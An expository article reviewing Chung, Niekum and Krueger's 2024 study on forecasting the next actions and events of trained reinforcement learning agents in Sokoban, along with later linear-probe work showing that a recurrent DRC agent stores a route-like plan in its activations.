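# Predicting the Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents: The Study by Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024)

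## The prediction problem, the four agents and the two methods

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, so that it collects as much reward as possible over time. Developers can measure a trained agent's score, but they cannot tell from the score what the agent will do in the next few seconds.

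Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) took up that narrower question in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Stephen Chung worked at the University of Cambridge, Scott Niekum at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and David Krueger at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. They took an early version to a workshop in Amherst in August 2024. The workshop's page, *Reinforcement Learning Safety Workshop (RLSW)* (2024), lists the auditing and monitoring of deployed systems among its topics. The full paper followed at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine learning conference.

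Chung and colleagues' motivating example is a self-driving car whose policy runs a red light to save travel time. Predicting this a few seconds ahead would give someone a chance to intervene. Passengers and other drivers are also safer if they know whether the car is about to turn left or right. In their conference slides, they call the problem "orthogonal" to safe reinforcement learning, which tries to train a policy that behaves well. Here the policy is already trained and fixed, and the task is only to predict its behaviour.

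Chung, Niekum and Krueger study the problem in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost. For this reason, *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the game to test planning when mistakes can be irreversible. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) uses a version with a 10 by 10 grid. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 per step. Most levels have more than one solution, so a forecaster who sees only the board must work out which one this particular agent is pursuing, often on a level that was not in the training data.

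### Why owning the policy does not give the forecast

Write $S_t$, $A_t$ and $R_t$ for the state, action and reward at step $t$. The forecaster knows the current state and the action the agent has just chosen. In action prediction the target is the distribution of the next $L$ actions:

$$\Pr(A_{t+1}, A_{t+2}, \dots, A_{t+L} \mid S_t, A_t)$$

Chung and colleagues set $L$ to 5 throughout. It may seem that anyone who holds the policy could simply read this distribution off. The policy does give $\pi(s,a)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, but only once the state is known, and the future states are not. The difficulty already shows at the very next action:

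$$\Pr(A_{t+1}=a' \mid S_t=s, A_t=a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\pi(s',a')$$

Here $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the environment moves from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$. The forecaster has the policy $\pi$ but not $P$, so every further step adds another unknown transition. The car's policy may determine how the car reacts to a pedestrian on the crossing, but not whether a pedestrian steps out.

A forecaster often cares less about the exact sequence of moves than about whether some particular thing will happen. For this second task, event prediction, the designer picks an indicator $g(s,a)$ that equals 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The target is the probability that it occurs at least once within the horizon:

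$$\Pr\big(g(S_j, A_j) = 1 \text{ for at least one step } j \text{ from } t+1 \text{ to } t+L \;\big|\; S_t, A_t\big)$$

Running the red light within a minute is an event of this kind, and so is standing on a certain tile within five moves.

The generalized value function, an existing tool in reinforcement learning, looks similar to the event probability. It estimates the expected discounted sum $\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k g(S_{t+k},A_{t+k})$, where the discount $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that shrinks the weight of later steps. Chung and colleagues prefer the event probability because the discounted sum is harder to interpret and can exceed 1. Suppose an agent is certain to stand on a tile at steps 1, 2 and 3 and at no other time, and $g$ is 1 when the agent is on the tile and 0 otherwise. The event probability is 1. With a discount of 0.97, the value that the Thinker agent described below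 uses in Sokoban, the sum is 0.97 + 0.941 + 0.913, or about 2.82. The sum also mixes how likely an event is with how long it lasts. An agent that has a one-half chance of standing on the tile at both steps 1 and 2, and otherwise never does, has a sum of about 0.96. An agent certain to stand there at step 1 alone has a sum of 0.97. The sums are almost equal, but the event probabilities are one half and one, a difference that matters to someone deciding whether to hit the brakes.

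Predicting the event is then an ordinary supervised learning problem. Chung and colleagues assume a record of transitions produced by the fixed policy, each labeled with whether the event occurred. They use these to train a separate neural network, the predictor, by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss, which penalizes assigning low probability to what happened. Temporal-difference methods, which are commonly used to learn value functions, do not directly apply because the horizon is short and fixed and the target is not a sum. In the state-action baseline, the predictor takes only $S_t$ and $A_t$ as input. The study examines which additional inputs are useful, provided they are available before the next state arrives. These can include any computation the agent performed in choosing $A_t$, as well as a simulation.

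### How the four agents choose a move

The agents differ most in whether they use a world model, a learned approximation of the environment that predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action. Running the model forward produces a rollout, a sequence of imagined states, actions and rewards. Chung and colleagues use "planning" only for interaction with a world model or simulator that informs the choice of later actions.

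**MuZero** plans with an algorithm that its designers wrote by hand. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, combined a learned model with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures from the current state. Each pass through the tree starts at the root and follows, at every node, the action with the highest value of

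$$Q(s,a) + p(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1+\log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

$Q$ is the action's average return over earlier passes, $p$ is the probability a neural network assigns to the action before any search, and $N$ counts visits. The constants are 1.25 and 19,652, so in searches of the usual size the last bracket stays close to 1.25. The second term is large for actions with a high $p$ and few visits. When a pass reaches the edge of the tree, the model predicts one new state and its value, and the algorithm updates the averages along the path. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 passes per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. The search visits good actions more often, so the algorithm uses the visit counts at the root to choose the move. Chung and colleagues always take the most visited action.

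The original MuZero model is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies, so its internal states need not correspond to anything in the environment. Chung and colleagues also replaced this model with one that predicts the actual picture of the board, and used the same architecture for all four agents so that differences between models would not affect the comparison.

That model comes from **Thinker**, the second agent, which learns how to search. In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger put 19 imaginary steps before every real one. At each imaginary step, the agent picks an action to try in the world model and chooses whether to jump back to the real current state and start a new line. It jumps back automatically when a line reaches five moves. The agent takes its twentieth action in the real environment. Only real steps earn reward, so training shapes the imaginary steps only by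 how much they improve the real moves. A compact vector called the tree representation saves the agent from remembering every imagined board. It holds the predicted reward and value, the mean and best returns found so far, and the visit counts, for both the root and the agent's current node.

Chung, Anokhin and Krueger illustrate a Sokoban position in which the trained agent imagined four rollouts, each pushing boxes in a different way, and then followed the third for its next five real moves. They also observed that the agent learned to abandon a rollout once it reached a position it could not recover from, which a standard tree search does not do.

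**DRC**, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, has no world model and no search procedure. Guez and colleagues built it from ConvLSTM layers, recurrent layers whose memory is laid out as a grid matching the puzzle. The network runs through its layers several times before each move, and each run is an internal tick. In the common DRC(3,3) configuration there are three layers and three ticks. If $f$ is one run through the stack, $i_t$ the encoded picture of the board and $h_t$ the network's memory, then

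$$h_t = f(f(f(h_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a DRC(3,3) network in which each layer's memory has 32 channels, so it holds 32 numbers for every position on the grid. Small output layers turn the result into a probability for each action. Because $h_{t-1}$ carries over from the previous move, DRC's next action can depend on earlier computation that is not visible on the current board.

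Guez and colleagues argued from behaviour that such a network plans. They made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more computation on the same picture, and the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network showed no such gain. But elaborate learned heuristics that also improve with time could produce the same result, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states. Later researchers addressed this doubt by decoding the network's plans.

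**IMPALA** is strictly the name of a training system, introduced by Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018). Many copies of the agent gather experience in parallel while a central learner updates the policy, correcting for the fact that the copies run slightly outdated versions of it. It is an actor-critic method, in which a network learns a policy and an estimate of future reward, and uses the estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. Espeholt and colleagues' larger network has 15 convolutional layers, which process images, and a recurrent memory. Chung and colleagues leave out the memory, so their IMPALA agent is a feed-forward network that takes in the board and produces a move in a single pass through its layers.

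The label "IMPALA" can mislead, because Guez and colleagues also trained DRC with the IMPALA algorithm, and Chung, Anokhin and Krueger trained Thinker with it. The IMPALA agent differs from the other agents in the comparison because it has neither a model to query nor repeated computation before a move.

### Three types and a hypothesis

Chung and colleagues sort the four agents into three groups. Explicit planning agents (MuZero and Thinker) consult a world model or simulator before acting. Implicit planning agents (DRC) have no model or planning algorithm but still behave as if they planned. Non-planning agents (IMPALA) have no model or planning algorithm, don't behave as if they planned, and typically do poorly in planning domains. Chung and colleagues say they adopted the distinction from earlier work. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes a related distinction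 but defines the terms differently. It calls a method explicit when people design the model learning and the planning algorithm by hand, and implicit when training optimises parts of that process against an outer objective. By that definition Thinker, which learns its own search, would be at least partly implicit. The grouping of Chung and colleagues is more useful for forecasting, because it matters to an observer whether the plan exists as a readable sequence of states and actions.

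Chung, Niekum and Krueger hypothesized that an explicit planner's plan would be the most useful to a predictor, because a person can usually interpret it. An implicit planner's plan, if it has one, is in its hidden activations. They expected these activations to carry some information about the future, and more than those of a non-planning agent, which may only encode a compressed description of the current board.

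### The inner state approach

The inner state approach gives the predictor part of the computation that produced the agent's current action. The full inner state is every intermediate number in that computation, which is far more than a predictor can use, so Chung and colleagues selected one part of it for each agent.

| Agent | Inner state the predictor receives | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
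| MuZero | The most visited rollout in the search tree | Visit counts determine the action, and the full search contains too many rollouts |
| Thinker | All rollouts and the tree representations | Nobody can tell beforehand which rollout the agent will follow, and there are only a few |
| DRC | The hidden states of the recurrent layers at every tick | Guez and colleagues proposed that these hold the plan |
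| IMPALA | The final convolutional layer | Earlier layers may only process the image, and later ones may hold only the current action and value |

Even the most readable of these does not guarantee what the agent will do. MuZero runs a new search at every step, and the next search can favour a different continuation from the one visited most in the previous search. The predictor therefore has to learn how much weight to give the rollout.

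The four inputs also differ in kind. MuZero and Thinker give the predictor imagined future boards with actions attached, which only an agent with a world model can supply. DRC and IMPALA give it activations that it must first learn to decode from a limited number of examples. If the predictor does better with the explicit planners, this may be partly because their world models have already done some of the forecasting, and not only because the agents' intentions are clearer.

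### The simulation-based approach

Agents without a world model can have one built for them. In the simulation-based approach the researcher trains a model alongside the agent, which never consults it, and then runs the agent inside it:

1. Give the model the current board and the action the agent has just chosen. It predicts the next board.
2. Show the predicted board to the agent's policy as if it were real, and record the action the policy picks.
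3. Feed that action back to the model, obtain the following board, and continue until the rollout covers the horizon.
4. Pass the whole rollout to the predictor along with the real state and action.

With a perfect model, the last step would be unnecessary, because the frequencies of outcomes over many simulations would converge on the true distribution. Chung and colleagues consider a perfect model unrealistic in most settings, so they keep the predictor, which can use data to learn where the rollouts tend to be wrong.

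Step 2 requires the model to predict raw states, here pictures of the board, because the policy takes them as input. The original MuZero model would not work for this because its internal states have no fixed meaning, although it works well for its own agent. Agents that act on abstract states are an exception, and Chung and colleagues mention Dreamer as one. Predicting the picture is feasible in Sokoban, but they concede that the approach may not suit problems such as real driving, where the model would have to predict camera images.

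Simulating an explicit planner is harder still, because the simulated agent has to plan too. To choose its action at the fifth simulated step, the agent must search five moves ahead from the fifth predicted board, which takes the model to the tenth step. In general, a horizon of $L$ requires a model that stays accurate for $2L$ steps, and a learned model's errors tend to grow with every step. Simulation also takes more computation, since five simulated decisions by Thinker involve 95 imaginary steps. Chung and colleagues therefore ran simulations for DRC and IMPALA and relied on the inner state for MuZero and Thinker, which already produce rollouts when choosing each move.

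In the slides, Chung and colleagues compare the two approaches to two ways of predicting what an animal will do. One can record its neurons and try to work out its plan, or put it in a controlled replica of its world and watch what it does. Recording requires access to the brain and some way to interpret the recordings. Using a replica avoids the need to understand the brain, but any difference from the real world can change the animal's behavior. Before the experiments, they conjectured that the inner state would probably give better predictions unless the replica was very close to the original.

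## The controlled experiments in Sokoban

Chung and colleagues trained the four agents in Sokoban for 25 million transitions each and then froze their policies. They recorded the agents playing and used 50,000 transitions to train each predictor, 10,000 to decide when to stop training it and 10,000 to test it. To find out how much data a predictor needs, they also trained it on smaller samples, down to 1,000 transitions. The test levels were separate from the training levels, according to Chung and colleagues' slides, so a predictor could not succeed by memorizing solutions.

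During the recordings, the agents followed greedy policies, which always take the most probable action instead of sampling one. Sokoban's rules are also deterministic. IMPALA has no memory, so it always makes the same move on the same board. The current board and action therefore fully determine its next five moves within the level.

For event prediction, Chung and colleagues colored one randomly chosen empty square blue in each level. The blue square works like any other empty square and carries no reward. The predictor has to forecast whether the agent will stand on it within the next five steps. This resembles cases where an observer cares about something the reward function leaves out.

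The predictor uses a convolutional network to compress each picture of a board into 128 numbers, then attaches the action taken there. The resulting sequence always starts with the real board, followed by the imagined boards of a rollout, four snapshots of DRC's memory, or IMPALA's last convolutional layer, depending on the agent and the method. A three-layer Transformer, a network that relates the items in a sequence to each other, processes the sequence and outputs probabilities for the five actions or for the event. The state-action baseline is the same predictor given only the real board and the current action.

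Chung and colleagues trained three agents per algorithm with different random seeds, and three predictors for each agent, for nine runs per setting. On a single A100 graphics processor, MuZero took about seven days to train, Thinker three, DRC two and IMPALA one.

### How they scored the forecasts

An action forecast counts as correct only if all five actions are right. Random guessing among the four directions would succeed about once in 1,024 attempts.

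Plain accuracy would be a poor measure for events. The agent can stand on at most five different squares in five steps, so it usually misses a randomly placed tile. If it reached the tile in one case out of ten, a predictor that always answered "no" would be 90% accurate and useless. Chung and colleagues therefore use the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of events correctly forecast, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of missed events. The score does not count correct "no" predictions, so the predictor that always predicts "no" gets zero.

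Both measures depend only on the predictor's final answer, not on its confidence. The original problem was to estimate a probability, but neither measure shows whether events forecast at 30% happen 30% of the time.

### Reading the inner states

With 50,000 training transitions, the baseline predictor for MuZero got all five actions right 40% of the time. When it also received MuZero's most visited rollout, it got them right 87% of the time. If errors on the five actions were independent, the accuracy per action would be the fifth root of these figures:

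$$0.40^{1/5} \approx 0.83 \qquad\qquad 0.87^{1/5} \approx 0.97$$

The error rate per action would then fall from about 17% to about 3%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that turns left when it was predicted to turn right will usually be on a different path for the following actions too. Without assuming independence, the average accuracy per action could be anywhere from 40% to 88% for the baseline and from 87% to 97% with the plan. The low ends apply if every failed forecast is wrong about all five actions, and the high ends if each is wrong about only one.

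Chung and colleagues give no other accuracy figures and show the remaining results in charts, so the direction of those results is clearer than their size. Thinker's rollouts improved prediction accuracy about as much as MuZero's plans did. This is somewhat more surprising than the MuZero result, because Thinker learned to carry out sequences of actions it had imagined, though nothing in its design requires it to.

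The evidence for DRC and IMPALA is weaker. In the paper, Chung and colleagues write that both agents' activations improved action prediction moderately. In their slides, they call the gain moderate for DRC but "minimal" for IMPALA, and add that this matches how much each type of agent plans. The discrepancy matters because they hypothesized that an implicit planner's activations would reveal more than a non-planner's. They claim support for this hypothesis in the slides, but the paper's text does not distinguish between the two agents' gains.

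Chung and colleagues leave two explanations for the gains open for interpretability research to settle. The activations may contain plans, or they may describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw picture. IMPALA's layer is computed from the current board alone, so it cannot contain any fact that the baseline lacks. Its only possible advantage is that the agent has already done some of the processing, which might amount to a partial plan or a convenient summary of the board. DRC's activations can also hold information from earlier moves.

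The planners' rollouts raised the F1 score for event prediction considerably, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not help. Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents may drop the blue tile from their representations because it does not affect the reward. This can only be part of the reason, because the predictor also receives the real board, including the blue tile. If it could decode the agent's path from the activations, it could check whether the path crosses the tile. Either the activations do not specify the path precisely enough, or the predictor could not learn to combine the activations with the board from its training examples. A rollout makes this check easier because it shows the character and the tile in the same image.

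The results might have depended on which part of the inner state the researchers picked, so they tried alternatives, none of which changed the overall pattern. When the predictor received MuZero's three most visited rollouts instead of one, action accuracy stayed about the same and event prediction got slightly worse. For DRC, the memory at the last tick worked about as well as the memory at every tick. Using all three of IMPALA's convolutional blocks instead of the last one slightly improved event prediction, probably because the earlier blocks still encode the blue tile.

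### Simulating the agents without a planner

In the second experiment, Chung and colleagues ran DRC and IMPALA for five steps in a learned world model and gave the predictor the resulting rollout. One rollout was enough because the policy and the model are both deterministic. These predictors did very well on both actions and events, and outperformed the predictors that were given MuZero's and Thinker's plans.

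This is because the world model was almost a copy of the game. The simulated agent sees nearly the same boards as the real one and makes nearly the same moves, so the predictor can take most of its answer directly from the rollout. MuZero's plan is less exact even with a good model, since its next search can change the plan.

The success on events also depended on how they trained the model. In the original Thinker, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger compared predicted and real boards through an encoder $g$ taken from the part of the model that predicts values and policies:

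$$L_{\text{feature}} = \lVert g(\hat{s}) - g(s) \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the predicted board and $s$ the real one. The encoder concentrates on features that matter for choosing actions, so the model can lower this loss without getting irrelevant details right, such as a blue tile that has no effect on the reward. For the forecasting study, Chung and colleagues added a second loss, the squared difference between the pictures themselves, so that the model would learn every visible feature. They gave the model no information about which event they would ask about, and they found that the extra loss did not harm the agents' play. But they report no event results without the extra loss, so it is unclear how much the event predictions depend on it.

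Chung and colleagues count this as an advantage of explicit planners, since designers can train a planner's world model to represent whatever they care about. Their own simulations suggest that the advantage comes from the world model and does not require a planner. DRC and IMPALA did not use a world model, yet a separately trained one made it possible to predict when they would step on the tile. The technique may also be harder to apply outside Sokoban. Chung, Anokhin and Krueger noted that treating every pixel as equally important suits Sokoban but may not suit a game such as Breakout.

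The comparison between reading a plan and running a simulation has a further weakness, which is visible from the combinations that the researchers tested:

| Agent | Inner state, default setting | Simulation, default setting | Inner state, degraded settings | Simulation, degraded settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Thinker | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| DRC | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
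| IMPALA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Chung and colleagues never simulated a planner, so when simulating DRC does better than reading MuZero's plan, the difference could come from the method, the agent or both. A fair test of the methods has to use the same agent. The default setting allows this for DRC and IMPALA, and simulation clearly did better than reading activations for these agents. It remains unknown whether simulating MuZero would do better than reading its plan.

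The agents also differed in skill. In earlier training runs by Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, Thinker solved 88% of levels after 20 million steps and the original DRC solved 80%. None of the other methods, including versions of MuZero and IMPALA, solved more than 21%. The MuZero agent in the forecasting study had a better world model and played better than the earlier versions, but Thinker was still the strongest of the four agents. A weak agent spends more time in positions it can no longer win, and its moves there may be easier or harder to forecast for reasons unrelated to planning. Comparing each agent with its own baseline removes some of this difference, but probably not all.

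### Degrading the world model

In the third experiment, Chung and colleagues made the world model worse in three ways:

- **Small model.** They cut the number of channels in the model's recurrent block from 128 to 32.
- **Stochastic environment.** They replaced 25% of the agent's actions with a no-op, which leaves the character where it is. The model predicts a single next board for each action and cannot represent chance.
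- **Partial observability.** They displayed the character at a random position within one step of its true position. The model uses only the current picture, so it can work out neither where the character is nor where the display will put it next.

To illustrate the failures, Chung, Niekum and Krueger gave each model a starting board and five "up" moves in a row. The default model predicted the boards correctly, with slight blurring. The small model's predictions showed a box passing through a wall, and the blue tile disappeared. In the predictions for the stochastic environment, the character gradually faded, and under partial observability it vanished completely.

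The fading would be expected from a model that minimizes squared error on pictures, because its best single prediction is an average of the possible boards. If nothing blocks the way, the probability that all five moves take effect is $0.75^5$, or about 24%. The most likely outcome, at about 40%, is that exactly four take effect. The averaged picture therefore spreads the character over several squares, with no more than about 40% of it on any one square.

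Action accuracy generally fell less for the predictors that read MuZero's and Thinker's plans than for those that used simulations of DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues argue that planning does not require an accurate picture of the future. MuZero's tree search, for example, mainly needs good predictions of values and rewards. The agents' models all share the Thinker architecture, which helps them make these predictions. Chung, Anokhin and Krueger explain that the part of the model that predicts values and policies also receives the real starting board and the sequence of actions, and can learn to disregard predicted pictures when they are poor.

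A simulated DRC or IMPALA agent has no such protection. Its policy takes the picture as input, and a board with a faint or missing character is unlike anything in its training, so its moves there may have little relation to its moves in the real game. In the slides, Chung and colleagues give the related reason that the planners trained with the imperfect model and could adapt to its errors, whereas DRC and IMPALA never had to deal with it.

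More generally, a plan made with a bad model can still be useful to a forecaster because it only has to match the agent's actions, even if it is wrong about their effects. Suppose MuZero's model wrongly predicts that a box will pass through a wall, and MuZero plans to push it there. MuZero will still walk up to the box and push. The forecast fails only later, when the real box has not moved and MuZero has to plan again.

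For predicting events, plans were more robust in some cases and simulations in others. Chung and colleagues conjecture that a poor model often gets the event itself wrong, so a plan that correctly gives the agent's actions no longer helps. For example, if the small model erases the blue tile, its rollout cannot show the character standing on it. To still forecast the event correctly, the predictor would have to find the tile on the real board and trace the planned moves to it. The slides' summary that the inner state approach is generally more robust is therefore better supported for actions than for events.

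### Harder targets and uncertain error bars

The main chart for the third experiment shows how far each score changed from its value in the default setting. A drop may mean that the rollouts became less informative or that the agent became harder to predict in general.

The stochastic environment shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose IMPALA is on a winding path where each move differs from the one before. When a no-op replaces its action, the board stays the same, so IMPALA chooses the same action again and the rest of the sequence shifts by one. The original sequence occurs only if five moves in a row take effect, which again has a probability of about 24%. Even a forecaster that understood the agent and the game perfectly could get no more than about 24% of such sequences completely right. This limit does not apply on a straight path, where repeating the action leaves the sequence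 unchanged.

One way to separate the two effects is to look at the baselines. Let $A$ be the accuracy with the plan or simulation and $B$ the baseline accuracy for the same agent, with a prime marking the degraded setting. The change in the value of the extra information is

$$(A' - B') - (A - B) = (A' - A) - (B' - B)$$

The main chart shows only $A' - A$. An appendix chart plots $A'$ and $B'$ for every agent, which allows the fairer comparison. However, Chung and colleagues base their claim about robustness on the raw change.

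The small-model setting is the least affected by this problem. DRC and IMPALA do not use the model to choose their moves, and they solved levels at about the same rate as in the default setting. Their behaviour should therefore be about as predictable, so a fall in prediction accuracy mostly reflects worse rollouts. For MuZero and Thinker, the smaller model changes both the plan and the agent's behaviour. Under partial observability, all four agents played badly, and the default results are a poor guide to how predictable their behaviour should be.

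A smaller drop in accuracy also does not mean a better forecast. The simulations started from a higher accuracy than the plans, so they could fall further and still be more accurate.

The statistical evidence is also thin, and Chung and colleagues describe it inconsistently. The text describes the error bars in the first experiment as the standard deviation across three predictors, the caption describes them as two standard errors across nine seeds, and the checklist submitted with the paper describes them as one sigma. For the same nine runs, a bar of two standard errors is two-thirds as long as a bar of one standard deviation.

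The nine runs are not independent either, because each group of three predictors learned from the same agent. If nearly all the variation came from differences between agents, a standard error that treated the runs as independent would be about half the correct size. This is unlikely to matter for a jump as large as 40% to 87%, but it could matter for the smaller gains of DRC and IMPALA.

In the degraded settings, Chung and colleagues trained only one agent per algorithm to save compute. The error bars there reflect differences between three predictors of that agent, so they don't show how a second MuZero or DRC agent would have behaved.

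## Evidence from inside the networks: does an agent without a world model store a plan?

The 2024 experiments left open whether DRC's hidden activations moderately improved the action forecasts because they hold a plan or only because they describe the board in a convenient form. Researchers can investigate this with linear probes. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes some of a network's activations and predicts a label that the researcher has chosen. If $g$ is the vector of activations, the probe gives each class $k$ a score

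$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts only the vectors $w_k$ and leaves the network alone. A probe this simple cannot solve a Sokoban level. If it can read the agent's later route from the activations, the network must already have done most of the work of finding that route.

Decoding a route from the activations does not prove that the network uses it, since they could contain the route without it affecting the agent's moves. To test for an effect, the researcher intervenes by adding $w_k$ to the activations, which pushes the probe's reading towards class $k$, and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. This test is needed to claim that the agent plans, but not to forecast its actions, because information that merely correlates with future actions still improves a forecast.

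### Two labels for every square

Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung, Usman Anwar, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and David Krueger applied both methods to DRC in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a DRC(3,3) agent for 250 million transitions, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen levels. Because Sokoban's rules are local, they guessed that a planning network would attach its plan to individual squares. They defined two labels for each square:

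- **Agent approach direction:** the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each label is up, down, left, right or "never", which means not again in this level. The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers can fill them in only after the level ends.

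A 1x1 probe receives the 32 activations at one square of one layer and has 160 parameters. A 3x3 probe also receives the activations at the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440. The baseline probes receive the same squares of the raw board. Most squares are labelled "never", so Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of the five classes and so gives the rare directions as much weight as "never". Averaging the class scores they list gives these values:

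| Probe input | Agent direction, 1x1 | Agent direction, 3x3 | Box direction, 1x1 | Box direction, 3x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Including the surrounding squares helps the baseline much more than it helps the other probes, which suggests that the network stores each square's label at that square. But the 1x1 baseline is easy to beat because it uses only the contents of one square, while the network's activations there can contain information from the whole board. The comparison shows that the network has combined distant information into something like a route, but not that it acts on the route.

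### A corridor that the agent must not block

One of Bush and colleagues' handmade levels shows what the probes detect. A box sits directly below a target, which is the only entrance to a 14-square corridor with another box and target at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box up onto the target, it earns a point but blocks the corridor and loses the level. It has to push the box to the right instead, then walk over the target into the corridor.

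After the network's first three ticks, the probe decodes the losing plan, in which the agent steps up onto the box's square. The researchers then make the agent stand still for several steps, during which a chain of arrows grows backwards from the far end of the corridor. Once the chain reaches the entrance, the arrow on the box's square changes from up to right. The target gets an arrow too, because the agent now has to walk over it. The agent loses this level if it has to move immediately, but solves it after standing still for five steps. Shorter corridors require less time. The agent solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without extra steps, but needed three extra steps to do the same with 14-square corridors.

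In other levels, the arrows also grew forwards from boxes, and several chains grew at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at the same time until the two halves meet. Their evidence is qualitative and comes mostly from levels they designed to make the process visible. They also found that, over 1,000 episodes, the decoded plans matched the agent's later behaviour better with each extra tick. Many methods other than bidirectional search would also produce this gradual improvement.

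### Changing the plan

For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution. In some, the agent could take two paths to the boxes. In others, it could push one box along two routes. Without interference, the agent took the short option. The researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step, and a direction vector at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. The success rates, over 200 levels of each kind, were:

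| Layer changed | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sent the agent along the longer path about 30% of the time, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points across sets of vectors. Disturbing the activations along the short path may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The strongest evidence is therefore the box result at layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors, success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route, so they suspect the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding squares.

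They also tried to improve the agent's play. It solved none of 200 corridor levels when it had to move immediately. Adding the correct arrow to the box's square or to the corridor entrance let it solve levels it otherwise lost, although how well this worked depended on the layer. Disruption alone is less likely to explain this result, because the agent had to find a solution it would normally miss. At least in this well-trained DRC agent, the activations contain a plan that affects its actions.

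### A map of the board, not a list of moves

Chung and colleagues needed the agent's next five moves in order, not just where it would go at some point in the level. In an appendix, Bush and colleagues trained separate probes to predict the agent's action at each step from one to ten steps ahead. Each probe received a whole layer of activations and had 10,240 parameters, 64 times as many as a 1x1 probe, but these probes beat the raw-board baseline only slightly. The network apparently stores its plan as a map of the board rather than a list of moves.

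Turning the map into a list of moves requires finding the agent, looking for an arrow that leads onto a neighbouring square, going to that square and repeating. The square that determines the fourth move therefore depends on where the first three moves lead. A linear probe can't follow the route this way because it always gives the same weight to the same square. The map can also be ambiguous, for example when two neighbouring squares have suitable arrows but the agent will visit one of them much later.

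This explains only part of DRC's moderate gain. Chung and colleagues' predictor was nonlinear, so it could in principle have learned to follow the arrows even though a linear probe failed. But it had less training data, with at most 50,000 transitions and one sequence of five moves as the target for each. Bush and colleagues used 106,600 transitions and labelled all 64 squares in each, which gives about 6.8 million labels per concept.

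The map also contains errors. At layer 3, the 3x3 probe gave the right direction for about 87% of the squares the agent would enter. If a forecast depended on five such squares and the errors were independent, all five would be right about half the time ($0.87^5 \approx 0.50$). This is a rough estimate, because the squares the agent will reach soon may be easier to predict than average.

Training time probably matters as well. Chung and colleagues stopped training after 25 million transitions, a tenth as many as Bush and colleagues used. Bush and colleagues probed their agent at intervals during its first 50 million transitions and found that most of the map formed in this period, though it was still somewhat less readable at 50 million than in the finished agent. The DRC agent in the forecasting study may therefore have had only a partial map.

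The map also makes it more puzzling that, in the 2024 study, DRC's activations did not help to predict whether the agent would step on the blue tile. A good map would show whether the agent will ever step on that square, so the predictor would only have to predict whether it will do so within five moves. Neither paper reports testing this directly by giving the decoded arrows to the 2024 predictor as an extra input.

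### Tracing the plan to single channels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation FAR.AI studied a separate DRC(3,3) network trained for two billion steps. They used the probe design of Bush and colleagues, whose work was still in progress. The box-direction probe reached an F1 score of 86.4% and the agent-direction probe 72.3%.

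Taufeeque and colleagues then tried to redirect the agent at individual steps. With the box-direction probe, they made it follow an arbitrary new direction 44% of the time, or 78% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. With the agent-direction probe, the figures were 7% and 21%. These rates are lower than most of those reported by Bush and colleagues, who always offered a workable alternative route. A random new direction may push a box somewhere it can never leave, and the interventions failed in such cases. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network uses a plan, but that their probes gave "very little evidence" of search.

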